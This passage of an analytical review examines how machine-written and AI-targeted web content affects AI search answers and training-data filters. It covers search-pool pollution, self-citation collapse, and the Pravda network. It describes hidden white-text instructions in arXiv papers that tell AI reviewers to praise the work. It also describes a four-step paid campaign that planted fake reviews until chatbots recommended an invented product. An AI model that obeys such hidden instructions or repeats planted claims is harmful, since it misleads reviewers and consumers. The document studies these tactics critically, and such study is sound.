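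### Machine-written pages in the search pool

In CHASE the number of documents stays the same, but on the web anyone with a language model can also add new pages. *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026), by researchers at the South Korean search company NAVER, studies how these additions affect search results.

The researchers took 1,000 queries from the MS MARCO dataset and collected ten pages for each from Google. They then prompted GPT-5-nano to act as an SEO specialist and write 20 more articles per query. Each article combined material from a random selection of the original pages and included their distinctive keywords. They added one article per query in each of 20 rounds, until machine-written pages made up two thirds of the pool.

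The experiment used two rankers, BM25 and an LLM ranker, and a language model answered each query from the top ten pages. The table shows how many of those ten were machine-written and how often the answer agreed with the dataset's reference answer.

| Machine-written share of pool | Share of top ten, BM25 | Correct answers, BM25 | Share of top ten, LLM ranker | Correct answers, LLM ranker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
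| 0% | 0% | 68.2% | 0% | 68.4% |
| 33% | 43% | 69.5% | 45% | 70.2% |
| 50% | 68% | 69.1% | 76% | 70.9% |
| 67% | 81% | 67.7% | 80% | 70.2% |

Both rankers favoured the machine-written pages. When these pages made up half of the pool, they filled about three quarters of the LLM ranker's top ten. But the answers were about as accurate as before, and with 1,000 queries, differences of a point or two could be due to chance.

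The rankers may have favored the new pages partly because those pages were more often correct. A judging model marked 67% of them correct against the reference answers, compared with 52% of the original pages. An article that combines several sources has more chances to include the right answer.

Yu and colleagues call the result "deceptively healthy" because accuracy hides a loss of diversity among the sources. The concern is reasonable, since all 20 new articles for a query draw on the same ten pages. If those pages share a mistake, the articles will probably repeat it, and a reader who sees it in eight places may take that as confirmation. However, the study counted machine-written pages and didn't measure how much their contents differed. At the end, about a fifth of the top ten still came from the original pages, and the share of machine-written pages under the LLM ranker had barely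 risen since the halfway point.

The results were very different for deliberately misleading pages. To make these, the researchers had a model write a clickbait article without using the original pages, then replace facts in it with plausible errors. These pages never made up more than 0.1% of the LLM ranker's top ten, but they filled 24% of BM25's top ten when they made up half of the pool, and 19% when they made up two thirds. The answering model then ignored nearly all of them, but accuracy with BM25 still fell from 68% to 66%.

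The same small model wrote both kinds of page and also served as the LLM ranker, so it can't have favoured the SEO articles simply because it wrote them. It is less clear that the ranker detected the false facts. The misleading pages were also clickbait, written without ten relevant sources to draw on, and the ranker may have placed them lower because they were less relevant. A better test would use pairs of articles identical except for one wrong fact.

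### Answers built on the model's own articles

Suppose a site owner asks a chatbot for the best light tents, turns the answer into an article and publishes it. The chatbot later finds the article and uses it to answer someone else. Druck and Smith (2026) simulated this cycle in *RAG Collapse*. They work for Graphite, which has a commercial interest in the subject because it advises businesses on becoming more visible in AI search.

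Each simulation began with real pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI answers had cited for a question. A model answered the question ten times from those pages. The researchers had it expand one or more of the answers into articles, added these to its sources, and asked the question again. In one version, the new articles replaced all the old sources at once, and in another they replaced one source per round. In the most realistic version, the articles joined a growing pool, and a search picked the model's sources from that pool.

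A simulation counted as collapsed when the ten answers had become essentially the same. For questions that compare products, people or places, this meant all ten named exactly the same ones. Of 1,528 simulations covering 1,019 questions, 79.6% collapsed. Even in the most realistic version, the rate was 74% to 83%, depending on the model and the type of question. When the researchers added no new articles, the answers did not collapse.

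Which answer survived depended partly on chance. In one run about the best Twitch streamers, a name that had appeared in half of the first answers ended up in all of them, while another that had appeared frequently disappeared. Nine runs of the same question ended with different lists. Questions whose first answers were longer and named more things were somewhat more resistant.

In the version that replaced one source at a time, the first replacement raised the share of comparison questions that had collapsed from 3% to 23%. The model cited its own articles 39% of the time, other machine-written pages 9% and human-written pages 7%. Better writing explained only part of this gap. Among sources that a judging model gave top marks for directness, organisation and relevance, the model's own articles were still cited 38% of the time, against 13% for the others.

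Druck and Smith suggest that the model prefers its own work, but acknowledge that they can't tell whether the style or the content causes this preference. The article contains the answer that the same model had just reached from almost the same sources, so the model's agreement with it isn't surprising. Replacing it with an article by another model, much as Roytburg and colleagues did with answers, would show whether the author matters. Druck and Smith plan a test of this kind.

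Collapse is also easier in the simulation than on the web. No new human-written pages appear during the 30 rounds, and every new article restates one of the model's own answers to the same question. Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* points out that the study doesn't prove that real AI search is collapsing, and that convergence is useful when a question has one right answer. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios the company was "constantly refining" its search indexing, ranking and model behaviour.

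### Quality and variety

None of these simulations shows a general fall in quality. CHASE found small changes in both directions, and in the NAVER experiment the SEO articles did not reduce accuracy. Druck and Smith measured how much the answers differed from one another but not whether they became worse, and answers that vary little may still be good.

The evidence is stronger that success with a ranker becomes a less reliable sign of quality or independent support. In CHASE, matching the winners became a weaker sign of a document's quality. In the NAVER experiment, ten search results drew on fewer independent sources than before. In Graphite's experiment, ten identical answers could reflect one article that the model had written itself. A search company that tracked only accuracy might miss these changes.

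Graphite's answers became more alike, but the documents in CHASE hardly did. Their average similarity, on a scale where 1 means identical, fell from 0.731 to 0.720 in retail and rose from 0.406 to 0.419 in books. The results probably differ because the rewriter in CHASE had to keep each document's own facts, while the new pages in the other two experiments took their content from existing pages or from the model's answers.

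If so, variety depends more on where authors get their material than on how they polish it. A tent reviewer who has a chatbot reorganise notes from two wet weeks of camping still adds an independent source to the web, whereas someone who publishes a chatbot's answer about which tents are best does not, even if the two pages look alike and rank equally well.

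## Field evidence that people already write for AI graders

The simulated authors in these experiments rewrite pages because researchers tell them to. It is harder to know whether real authors write for AI graders, because a tent review that opens with its verdict could be meant for a chatbot, a hurried reader or both. Most of the evidence comes from people who noticed a campaign, companies that sell this kind of rewriting, and researchers who planted their own texts.

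### Hidden instructions in research papers

Writers' intent to influence AI graders is easiest to see in text they hid from human readers. In July 2025 Nikkei Asia reported finding instructions to AI reviewers in 17 papers on the preprint server arXiv. The authors, mostly computer scientists, came from 14 institutions in eight countries. They had hidden the instructions in white text or tiny letters, and in some cases told the AI to give only a positive review. One author, a professor at Waseda University in Japan, defended the practice as a way to counter "lazy reviewers" who use AI. But an instruction to mention an odd word would catch those reviewers just as well without asking for praise.

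Nikkei's search did not show whether any of the 17 papers got a better review. Even so, the organisers of ICML, a large machine-learning conference, declared such hidden prompts scientific misconduct, and another conference, ICLR, banned them in its 2026 rules.

ICML then used the same trick on its reviewers. For the 2026 conference, it hid instructions in the submitted papers that made AI-written reviews include telltale phrases. It rejected nearly 500 papers by reviewers who had agreed not to use AI in their reviewing but used it anyway. Hidden text therefore reaches AI reviewers and can change what they write, although getting them to include a phrase is easier than getting them to raise a score.

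### Reddit posts and planted reviews

Companies that want a chatbot to mention their products can post on sites that chatbots search. In *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, Koebler (2026) reports on r/biohackers, a Reddit forum about supplements and experimental drugs. Its moderators announced in late May that they would ban new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. They said companies selling these products were using the forum to get into AI answers.

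Moderators see far more of a forum's spam than its readers do, so their account is good evidence that companies are trying to influence chatbots' answers. It doesn't show how often the companies succeed, because moderators can't see why a chatbot gives a particular answer. They also named a surge of interest in peptides and heavy AI use on the forum as causes. A Cornell Tech study of research agents suggests that even a very short comment can be enough.

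On 15 March 2026, the consumer-rights programme of China's state broadcaster, CCTV, exposed a trade in planted reviews. China Media Project's *AI Poisoning* (2026) describes how an industry insider demonstrated the practice at CCTV's request, using the Liqing GEO Optimization System, a program openly for sale on a Chinese shopping site. The insider invented a smart band called the Apollo-9 and published AI-written reviews attributed to imaginary customers and experts. Within hours a popular chatbot was recommending the band, and three days later several AI systems were doing so.

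The planted text included a claim that the band had "quantum-entanglement sensors", according to The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026), so the chatbots evidently did little to check whether the claims made sense. But the broadcast did not name the two chatbots it showed, as TechRepublic's *China Probe* points out, so the test is impossible to repeat exactly.

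The Apollo-9 was a staged test, but *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (Beijing Youth Daily, 2026) also describes a real product. A little-known liquor brand used small websites to publish articles that ranked it above China's most famous brands, and several AI systems then listed it among the country's top ten. The newspaper found in June that the trade had survived the broadcast and become better known from the publicity. Sellers now prefer phrases such as "source management" to promises of influencing a model's answers. Many of their customers are small or new brands that can't afford advertising on the big platforms.

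The newspaper describes how a typical job works:

1. The seller and the client choose which AI systems to target and which questions buyers are likely to ask.
2. The seller asks those questions and records that the brand is missing from the answers.
3. It publishes articles on paid news sites, which it believes the models trust more, and on cheaper blogging accounts.
4. It asks the questions again and adjusts the articles until the brand appears.

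This is the same trial and error that spammers used on search engines. But the before-and-after test can make a seller's work look more effective than it was, because AI answers vary from one run to the next. When Chen and Koudas put the same questions to ChatGPT twice on one day, the two sets of cited pages overlapped by only 15%. Brand names vary less than cited pages, but a seller who keeps asking will sometimes see a client's name in an answer by luck. An executive at the news site People's Daily Online also told the newspaper that an AI system may collect low-quality promotional articles and treat them as noise.

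AI companies have started to respond. In October the Chinese developer DeepSeek announced a search service that it said would filter out GEO manipulation. In a commentary on the announcement, *留给GEO的时间不多了 AI推荐需更可信*, 寻空 (2026) notes that a promise to filter manipulation does not mean the service can recognise all of it.

### The growth of AI content farms

Some content farms now fill their pages with AI-written text. Flynn and Fischer (2026), in *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization*, report that monthly ad requests from such pages rose from 184 million in January 2026 to 834 million in September. A page sends an ad request when it loads and has ad space to fill. The data come from DoubleVerify, a company that measures online advertising. It counted more than five times as many of these sites in the second quarter as a year earlier, while their traffic quadrupled, so average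 traffic per site fell somewhat.

The article links this growth to competition over what chatbots recommend. That may be part of the explanation, but the figures, which measure AI-written pages and visits to them, don't show why the pages were made. Many of these sites may still be meant to attract ordinary search traffic, because a content farm earns nothing when a chatbot uses its article and the reader never visits. DoubleVerify may also have become better at recognising such pages.

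### Made-up topics on the live web

Some people have tested AI search by publishing false information online. The BBC journalist Thomas Germain wrote an article on his personal website naming himself the best tech journalist at eating hot dogs. Within 24 hours, Google's AI answers and ChatGPT were repeating the claim, though Claude was not, according to Search Engine Journal's *The AI Slop Loop*. The marketer Deana Burke invented a deodorant brand and gave it a three-page website and one Substack article. MediaPost's *Phony Deodorant Brand Is Quickly Recommended By AI* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and other models were recommending it three weeks later.

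These stories show that chatbots can repeat a false page, but not how often they do, because people seldom write about a hoax that no chatbot repeated. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), at Fudan University in Shanghai, ran a larger experiment that recorded failures as well as successes. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, they first asked ten AI search tools 120 questions and noted which websites the tools cited. They then chose nine often-cited sites where they could publish.

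In April 2026 the researchers posted three articles on each site: one about an invented concept, one about a familiar debate about technology, and one about an invented product. Every article contained distinctive phrases or figures so that they could recognise its content in the tools' answers. They then questioned the tools for seven days.

| Topic | Tools that cited an article | Answers citing an article* | Answers repeating a distinctive detail* |
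|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 63% | 32% |
| Technology debate | 3 of 10 | 19% | 4% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36% | 5% |

*Counting only tools that cited an article on the topic, from the day they first did so.

Across all 1,004 answers, 17.5% cited one of the articles and 7.5% repeated a distinctive detail. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, notes that four English-language tools cited the invented concept and that the other topics mostly failed. The tools probably had no other pages to draw on for the invented concept, whereas a shopper's question brings up real products. Liu and colleagues are cautious about explaining the difference because the type of question also varied across the three topics.

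The planted articles did better in a second round. Liu and colleagues invented ten more topics, including household products, places and food, and published three posts on each. Nine of the ten topics got into at least one tool's answers, and a typical one reached about half of the tools. So topics other than abstract concepts can get into the answers, despite the failures in the first round. But because all ten topics were invented, the second round is weak evidence about a crowded subject such as light tents.

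Where the researchers published made a large difference. In all five matched comparisons, an article on a site the tools often cited appeared in answers before a similar article on a site they rarely cited. The best result for a rarely cited site took 20 posts. On a self-hosted WordPress site, 40 posts produced no citation within a week. This looks discouraging for the tent reviewer, although Germain and Burke succeeded with their own small sites, and Burke waited three weeks rather than one.

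Liu and colleagues also paid a GEO seller $14 to promote an invented research method. The seller published 13 posts on five sites within 28 minutes of payment. An hour later, the Chinese chatbot Doubao was citing one of them and repeating its invented details. A single purchase doesn't give a success rate, but it shows how cheap an attempt can be.

The researchers wrote all their articles in the style that GEO guides recommend, with subheadings, questions and answers, and statistics. They had no plainly written articles for comparison, so the experiment shows that outsiders can get text into AI answers, but not that writing for the grader helped. *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared writing styles on live pages, but the AI systems were given the pages' addresses, so they didn't have to find them.

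### What studies of ordinary citations can show

Two large studies of pages that AI systems already cite found that the usual GEO advice seems to work when one compares pages across the whole web, but that most of the effect disappears among pages on the same site.

Chen and Koudas sent questions about home internet and specialised business software to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity every day for 90 days, and collected 468,037 citations. In the home-internet dataset, the larger of the two, pages with an FAQ section had 18% more citations than pages without one. When they compared pages on the same site, those with an FAQ section had 3% fewer citations, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

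This can happen because popular sites use FAQs more. In the study, 43% of pages in the most-cited quarter of sites had one, compared with 23% in the least-cited quarter. Suppose a popular site and an obscure one have 100 pages each, with those shares of FAQs. Every page on the popular site gets 20 citations and every page on the obscure site gets 10, with or without an FAQ. The averages are then:

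with an FAQ: (43 × 20 + 23 × 10) / 66 = 16.5

without an FAQ: (57 × 20 + 77 × 10) / 134 = 14.3

Pages with an FAQ appear to get 16% more citations even though the FAQ has no effect on citations. A GEO seller could make this comparison in good faith and wrongly conclude that adding an FAQ increases citations.

One kind of feature still predicted citations among pages of the same site. Pages whose titles and paragraphs closely matched the questions people asked had more citations, by about 14% to 16% for a typical difference in how well they matched. But all fourteen page features the researchers measured together explained only 2.8% of the variation in ChatGPT's citations between pages of the same site, so knowing them would barely improve a guess about which of a site's pages ChatGPT cites most. How often a page turned up in ChatGPT's own searches explained 32%.

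Content still seems to matter. ChatGPT cited only pages that its searches had returned, and a page's content can affect whether a search finds it. The 2.8% figure also leaves out pages with fewer than two citations. When Chen and Koudas compared cited pages on the internet providers' sites with pages that were never cited, a typical improvement in the best-matching paragraph multiplied the odds of being cited by almost 12. Matching the question seems to matter a great deal for whether a page is cited at all, and much less for how often it is cited.

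*What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models?* (Moore and Dunne, 2026) draws on about two million citations collected over six months from four AI systems, using questions about 19 business-software companies. That total can mislead, because Moore and Dunne analysed the features of only about 10,000 pages and used 4,015 in their main model. Both work for Discovered Labs, a company that measures and advises on AI visibility.

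They too found that overlap between a page's words and the questions was the best predictor among page features. A typical difference in overlap went with about 30% more citations. Page speed and FAQs mattered little when the researchers compared pages within the same site. It is less clear how much the page features together add to knowing which site a page is on, since the paper's text gives 13 percentage points but figures in a table imply about 7. When fitted to earlier citations, the main model explained less than 2% of the variation in those from April 2026.

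Neither study can show that editing a page causes more citations. Comparing pages within a site removes the effect of the site's popularity, but a company may put more work into its most important pages, which could make them better matched to buyers' questions and also better in other ways. A site owner could test this better by editing a random half of the site's pages and comparing the two halves over several months. Such evidence is scarce. For lasting gains across several AI systems, Martinez could cite only one suggestive study without random assignment and a few industry claims.

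The studies also don't show why a page looks the way it does. Many FAQs date from when site owners wrote them for Google's ordinary search results. To show that authors are adapting to AI, researchers would need to track the same pages while AI search spread and see which ones changed.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a set of websites that republish pro-Russian material, mostly from Russian state media and Telegram channels, in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, estimated in February 2025 that the network was publishing at least 3.6 million articles a year. The group argued that the intended audience might be AI models, noting that the sites were awkward for people to use and had no search function. It called the tactic "LLM grooming".

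A month later NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It asked about each claim neutrally, then with a leading question, and then in the role of someone trying to spread it. The chatbots repeated the claims about a third of the time, and seven of the ten cited Pravda articles.

Maxim Alyukov, Mykola Makhortykh and colleagues disputed this interpretation in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). In their own test of four chatbots, 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites, often while describing the claim as unverified or disputed. The references appeared mainly in answers to narrow questions that reliable outlets had hardly covered. The researchers call this lack of coverage a data void and argue that chatbots cite the network because they find little else.

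Much of the difference between 33% and 5% could come from the questions, since NewsGuard chose claims that the network had promoted and included prompts designed to bring them out. The 5% figure is probably closer to what an ordinary user would see, though neither group sampled real users' questions. The Fudan experiment makes the data-void explanation more believable, because its planted articles did best on a concept that nobody else had written about.

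However, the network could still have been built to influence chatbots, since someone with that aim could deliberately fill data voids by publishing millions of articles. The sites' poor design is consistent with an AI audience, but also with a cheap operation aimed at ordinary search engines. There is therefore much better evidence that chatbots sometimes cite the network than that its owners built it for them.

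### Live search or training

Almost all the effects in these cases came through live search, in which a model reads a page while it writes an answer. In the Chinese campaign, the Apollo-9 appeared in answers within hours, faster than developers usually collect new pages, train a model on them and release it. An expert at a Chinese government research institute also distinguished live search from training in comments to the Beijing Youth Daily, and compared the live effect to giving the model a doctored reference room. However, the AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Data Poisoning via GEO Manipulates Recommendations and Misleads Consumers in China* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes the campaign as poisoning training data.

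Removing a page doesn't immediately remove its effect on search. Liu and colleagues deleted their articles after 11 days, and Doubao was still citing them over the next four days. Some of the tools probably kept old copies in a search index or cache. Even so, search tools retain a deleted page for much less time than a trained model retains what it learned from one.

What a model learned in training affects which brands it recommends. In Chen and Koudas's study, 46% of the brand names that ChatGPT added on its own had no support in any page it cited. ChatGPT also included a brand in its searches 67% of the time when the underlying model already recommended that brand from memory, compared with 11% otherwise. A brand that gets into a model's memory could therefore also become easier to find in live search.

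Chen and Koudas suggest that changing what a model learns about a brand in training could become an effective strategy, but they did not test this, and none of the campaigns described here provides a test. A test would require planting text before a developer collects its training data, then querying the finished model with search turned off.

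## Machine-written text in web crawls and the filters that admit it

The marketing campaigns described so far reached chatbots through live search. For the same text to reach a model through training, a crawler has to copy the page and the developer's filters have to keep it. Researchers have measured how much machine-written text crawlers copy, but they know much less about text written for AI graders.

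### How much of the web is machine-written

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 Common Crawl crawls dated January 2019 to August 2026. They estimate that 24% of the pages in the August 2026 crawl contained text that a language model had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from February 2023 to January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

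The researchers sorted sites into six tiers by PageRank. The top tier has only about 900 sites, such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, and 11.6% of its pages contained machine-written text. The bottom tier holds 90% of all sites, mostly small businesses, local organisations and personal pages, and 27.5% of its pages did. The two lowest tiers supplied 79% of the growth since December 2021, only somewhat more than their 70% share of the pages.

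Language and type of site matter more. The estimate is 33% for English-only pages and 17% for pages with no English, and it is 29.5% for .com addresses and about 6% for .edu and .gov addresses.

These estimates correct for the detector's mistakes, which are large. The main detector was Open Pangram, a small language model trained to recognise machine-written text. To count its false alarms, the researchers ran it on crawls from before 2022, when almost nobody published machine-written pages. It flagged 4.5% of the English pages and 28.5% of the bilingual ones. A newer commercial detector flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from the same period, and neither was among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged, so Open Pangram's flags were almost certainly errors. On labelled test texts, it caught about 72.5% of fully machine-written English. A simplified version of the correction for English pages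 is:

share flagged = 0.725 × true share + 0.045 × (1 − true share)

If 33% of pages are machine-written, the detector flags about 27%, so it undercounts them. On bilingual pages it produces more false alarms than misses, so it would flag about 37% if 20% were machine-written.

The correction is weakest for languages other than English. In those languages, the detector caught only 36% of the machine-written test texts, all from 2023 models. More than half of the non-English pages were in languages that none of the test sets covered. The researchers also ran a second detector, Binoculars, on pages with English text, but according to their model it did little better than chance on real web pages. The estimate therefore depends mainly on one detector. The published range of 22.9% to 24.4% is probably too narrow.

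### Why other estimates differ

In the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) used the same archive and detector. They took 10,000 English pages from each of 49 crawls and found signs of AI authorship in 10% of those from July 2026. Visokay and colleagues' estimate for English pages from a month later is more than three times as high.

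Two differences in method could explain most of this gap. Pew reported the share of pages flagged, without adjusting for machine-written pages that the detector missed. Visokay and colleagues also excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, 42% of everything crawled, and Pew describes no such limit. If 33% of the longer pages are machine-written and the detector catches 72.5% of those, it flags 24% of the longer pages. If short pages make up 42% of the sample and the detector flags none of them, the overall share flagged falls to 14%. This rough calculation leaves some of the difference unexplained. Pew also set its own cut-off for the detector's score.

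Among pages published since the release of ChatGPT, the Pew Research Center's figure rises to 35%. But only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date in their code, according to Pew's description of its methods. In a sample of 10,000, that leaves at most 1,500 dated pages, and they aren't a random selection.

Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, also arrived at 35% for new English-language websites in the first half of 2025. They sampled addresses from the Internet Archive, took the oldest saved copy of each page, and ran a commercial detector on its longest paragraph. The match with Pew is partly coincidence, because the figures are about a year apart and the share was rising quickly.

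*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) counts whole sites instead of pages. Its method scores 15 pages from a site with a detector and labels the site machine-written only if most of its prose appears to be. This cancels out many of the detector's errors on single pages. In tests on sites of known origin, the method wrongly labelled about 0.1% of human-written sites and missed about 2% of machine-written ones.

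| Study | What it counted | Period | Share machine-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages | August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages only in English | August 2026 | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites | First half of 2025 | 35% |
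| He and Govindan | English sites first captured in early 2026 | Early 2026 | 21% |
| He and Govindan | Sites in Bing's results for how-to questions | 2025 | 14% |

Much of the variation comes from mixing old pages with new ones. A crawl contains many pages that people wrote before ChatGPT existed, so the machine-written share is always higher among new pages than in the whole crawl. He and Govindan's 21% is also for new sites, which they dated by each site's earliest capture in their sample. Across all the sites they sampled from 2020 to 2026, the share was 7.3%.

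Detectors are also falling behind the models. He and Govindan used Binoculars, which had worked well on sites they made with the website builder Wix in 2025. They made 67 new Wix sites in September 2026, after Wix overhauled its software, and their method detected none of them. It also missed every test site written by GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5. A commercial detector caught all the new Wix sites, but using it on 100,000 sites would have cost more than $100,000. He and Govindan therefore treat their figures as lower bounds.

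Bestvater and colleagues found evidence of growth that doesn't depend on a detector. They counted writing habits typical of chatbots in pages published since ChatGPT's release. Em dashes were about twice as common in recent crawls as in those of early 2023, and sentences of the form "it's not just X, it's Y" were nearly three times as common. Some people have no doubt picked up these habits from chatbots, and others already had them, but the increase is consistent with the detectors' findings.

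### What more machine-written text has changed

Dolezal and colleagues also tested several common beliefs about machine-written text. They found no significant link between the share of machine-written sites in a month and the rate of false statements in that month's sample, and no significant loss of variety in writing style. In a survey, 75% of US adults agreed that they were running into false information more often as AI content spread, and 83% believed that writing style was becoming less varied.

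The study found that machine-written sites were more cheerful and more alike in meaning than other sites. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity between two machine-written sites was 0.070, about a third higher than the 0.053 for other sites. Both figures are close to zero, so two random sites still have very little in common.

This is reassuring about accuracy but not conclusive. The comparison across months has only 33 data points, so it could easily miss a modest change. Anything else that changed steadily over those months could hide a real effect or produce a false one.

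### Motives behind machine-written sites

The detectors in these four studies test for traces of a language model's writing, whatever the author's purpose, so none of the studies measures grader-adapted text. The 24% would include a page about blocked drains that a plumber generated with a chatbot without knowing about generative engine optimization (GEO), but not a page that someone edited by hand to score well with an AI ranker. The figure therefore can't be used as an upper or lower limit on the amount of adapted text.

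He and Govindan come closest to addressing motive. They found a clear financial incentive, such as advertising or a service for sale, on 80% of the machine-written sites in their Common Crawl sample and 60% of the others. Among sites in Bing's results, the two percentages were nearly the same. An incentive to attract visitors also doesn't prove that anyone adapted the text to a grader.

One group of 32 machine-written sites had no advertising, but every one of them linked to customers of a Russian network that sells links to raise search rankings. Link farms like this predate machine-written text. Another 18 sites, all paid through the same advertising account, had together published more than 290,000 posts, with each site covering one narrow subject such as eggs. Other sites had taken over dormant addresses, including HackySackGame.com, which was once an empty placeholder and now offers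 advice on injuries.

These are old search-engine tricks, and Bing didn't seem to penalise the sites that use them. The median rank in its results was 12 for machine-written sites and 11 for other sites. It is unclear how many owners of the machine-written sites were also thinking of AI answers.

Common Crawl's archive holds old and new versions of many pages, so researchers could search it for the changes that GEO guides recommend.

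### How a quality classifier chooses pages

A page in a crawl still has to pass the developer's filters. The first filters are usually simple rules about length, punctuation and repetition, which do little to stop machine-written text. He and Govindan used such rules from Dolma, an open toolkit for building training data, to discard pages without proper prose. Every machine-written site they counted had at least 15 pages that passed.

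Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *One Model Is Not a Crowd*. They had language models write YouTube comments, which remained usable after the kind of filtering that developers apply before training. These results are unsurprising, because developers designed the filtering rules to catch gibberish and menus, which chatbots rarely write.

The next filter is a quality classifier. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and data, developed the FineWeb classifier and used it to select an educational dataset called FineWeb-Edu. The classifier copies the scores, from 0 to 5, that a large language model gave to web pages. According to *The FineWeb Datasets*, the large model added a point for each criterion a page met. The first point was for some basic information relevant to education, the third for coherent text suitable for schools, and the fifth for outstanding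 teaching material.

To copy these scores, the developers used an existing model to turn each page into a list of numbers that represents its content. They then fitted a simple formula to predict the large model's score from those numbers, on 410,000 of the scored pages, and tested it on another 50,000. They rounded each predicted score to a whole number and dropped every page below 3.

The developers prompted the large model to score pages with primary and middle school in mind, because they worried that it would otherwise favour highly technical pages such as the abstracts of research papers.

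On the test pages, the small model's decisions matched the large model's fairly well, with an F1 score of 82%. The F1 score falls when a filter keeps pages it should drop or drops pages it should keep. But the test used the large model's own scores as the correct answers, so it measures how closely the small model copies the large one, not whether the large model judged the pages well.

Lowering the cut-off by one point on the five-point scale makes the dataset about four times larger. *GneissWeb* (2025) reports that a second version, with the cut-off at 2 instead of 3, kept 5.4 trillion tokens rather than 1.3 trillion. The developers chose 3 because it gave the best balance of results on standard tests.

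The classifier's scores also depend on subject, so a tent review is at a disadvantage however carefully the reviewer tested the tent. Compared with the data it was filtered from, FineWeb-Edu has a larger share of text about education, history and politics, and a smaller share about business, entertainment and travel.

### Classifiers that compare two piles

Other developers skip the scoring and train a small model to tell two piles of text apart. One pile is a collection they consider good, and the other is ordinary web text. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, analyse what such a classifier rewards. If it works perfectly, its score for a page is:

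score = good / (good + web)

Here "good" is how common pages of that kind are in the good pile, and "web" is how common they are in ordinary web text. Suppose textbook extracts make up 4% of the good pile and 1% of the web, while forum answers make up 6% of both. An extract scores 0.8 and a forum answer 0.5, even though forum answers are more common in the good pile, because the score depends on how common a kind of page is there relative to the web.

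Nait Saada and colleagues found that these filters improve models' test results, which is why developers like them. The improvement seems to come mostly from throwing out bad pages. They conclude that the filters' score measures similarity of style or subject more than general quality.

If an adapted style spreads across the web, the second number in the formula rises, and a classifier trained on a fresh crawl will give that style a lower score, which could partly counteract the spread. This fails if the good examples also contain the style, and some developers include machine-written text among them. *MiniCPM4* (2025), a report on a family of small language models, lists textbook-style material written by language models among its good examples. A classifier trained on such examples could give higher scores to text that reads like a chatbot's, although that report doesn't test for this.

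### How widely developers use these filters

Quality classifiers have become a standard part of building a language model. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz list Llama 3, EuroLLM and SmolLM3 among the models that rely on them, along with three of the best-known public datasets. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) describes building an Arabic model with both kinds of classifier, one that separates good text from bad and one that scores educational value. Reflection AI also used a classifier for its November 2026 model. The largest companies publish little about their filters, so outsiders can't tell what share of new models depends on a classifier.

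A single classifier can also affect many models, because developers share the datasets it filters. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) describes a multilingual model whose developers used FineWeb-Edu ready-made, so they adopted the classifier's selection criteria without running it themselves.

The version they used contained pages from crawls up to October 2024. Visokay and colleagues estimate that roughly a tenth of the pages crawled at that time contained machine-written text. The share in the whole dataset was probably much lower, since its crawls go back to 2013. That share will rise as developers add newer crawls, unless their filters remove machine-written pages.

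### The same page in Wikipedia's style

If a classifier mostly recognises a style, an author could get a page accepted by changing only its style. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested this on 100,000 random web pages. They had a language model rewrite each page like a Wikipedia article, telling it to keep every fact, add none, and stay within 10% of the original length. Then they scored both versions with three public classifiers, FineWeb-Edu's and two from Nvidia.

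| Classifier | Mean score before | Mean score after | Pages newly admitted at a cut-off of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| Nvidia (Mixtral version) | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| Nvidia (Nemotron version) | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The paper gives inconsistent figures for the FineWeb-Edu classifier. The abstract gives about 7%, but the main text gives 6% and attributes the 7% to one of Nvidia's classifiers. This discrepancy doesn't change the conclusion.

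Six per cent may sound small, but FineWeb-Edu kept only about 9% of the tokens it started with. If every author restyled their pages, the dataset could grow by something like two thirds with no new information in it. (This compares pages with tokens, so it is only a rough guide.)

One published example is a review of a cup of tea with chocolate chips in it. The chatty, first-person original scored 0.52, while the rewrite, which has a heading and calls the reviewer "a user", scored 2.76. FineWeb-Edu's developers rounded their scores, so the rewrite would count as a 3 and go into a dataset of educational text. A short post inviting readers to reply with a haiku rose from −0.04 to 1.79, which is still too low for inclusion. The score hardly changed for a page that was already educational, about a classroom exercise on binary code.

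When the researchers sorted pages into 26 subject categories and repeated the test with FineWeb-Edu's classifier, the average score rose in every category.

The developers may have wanted part of the increase, since the scoring prompt includes coherence and organisation as criteria and a rewrite can tidy a messy page. The experiment also didn't compare Wikipedia style with other styles, and a language model asked simply to tidy each page might have raised the scores just as much. Neither point explains the result for the tea review, because neither version of it contains anything a school would teach.

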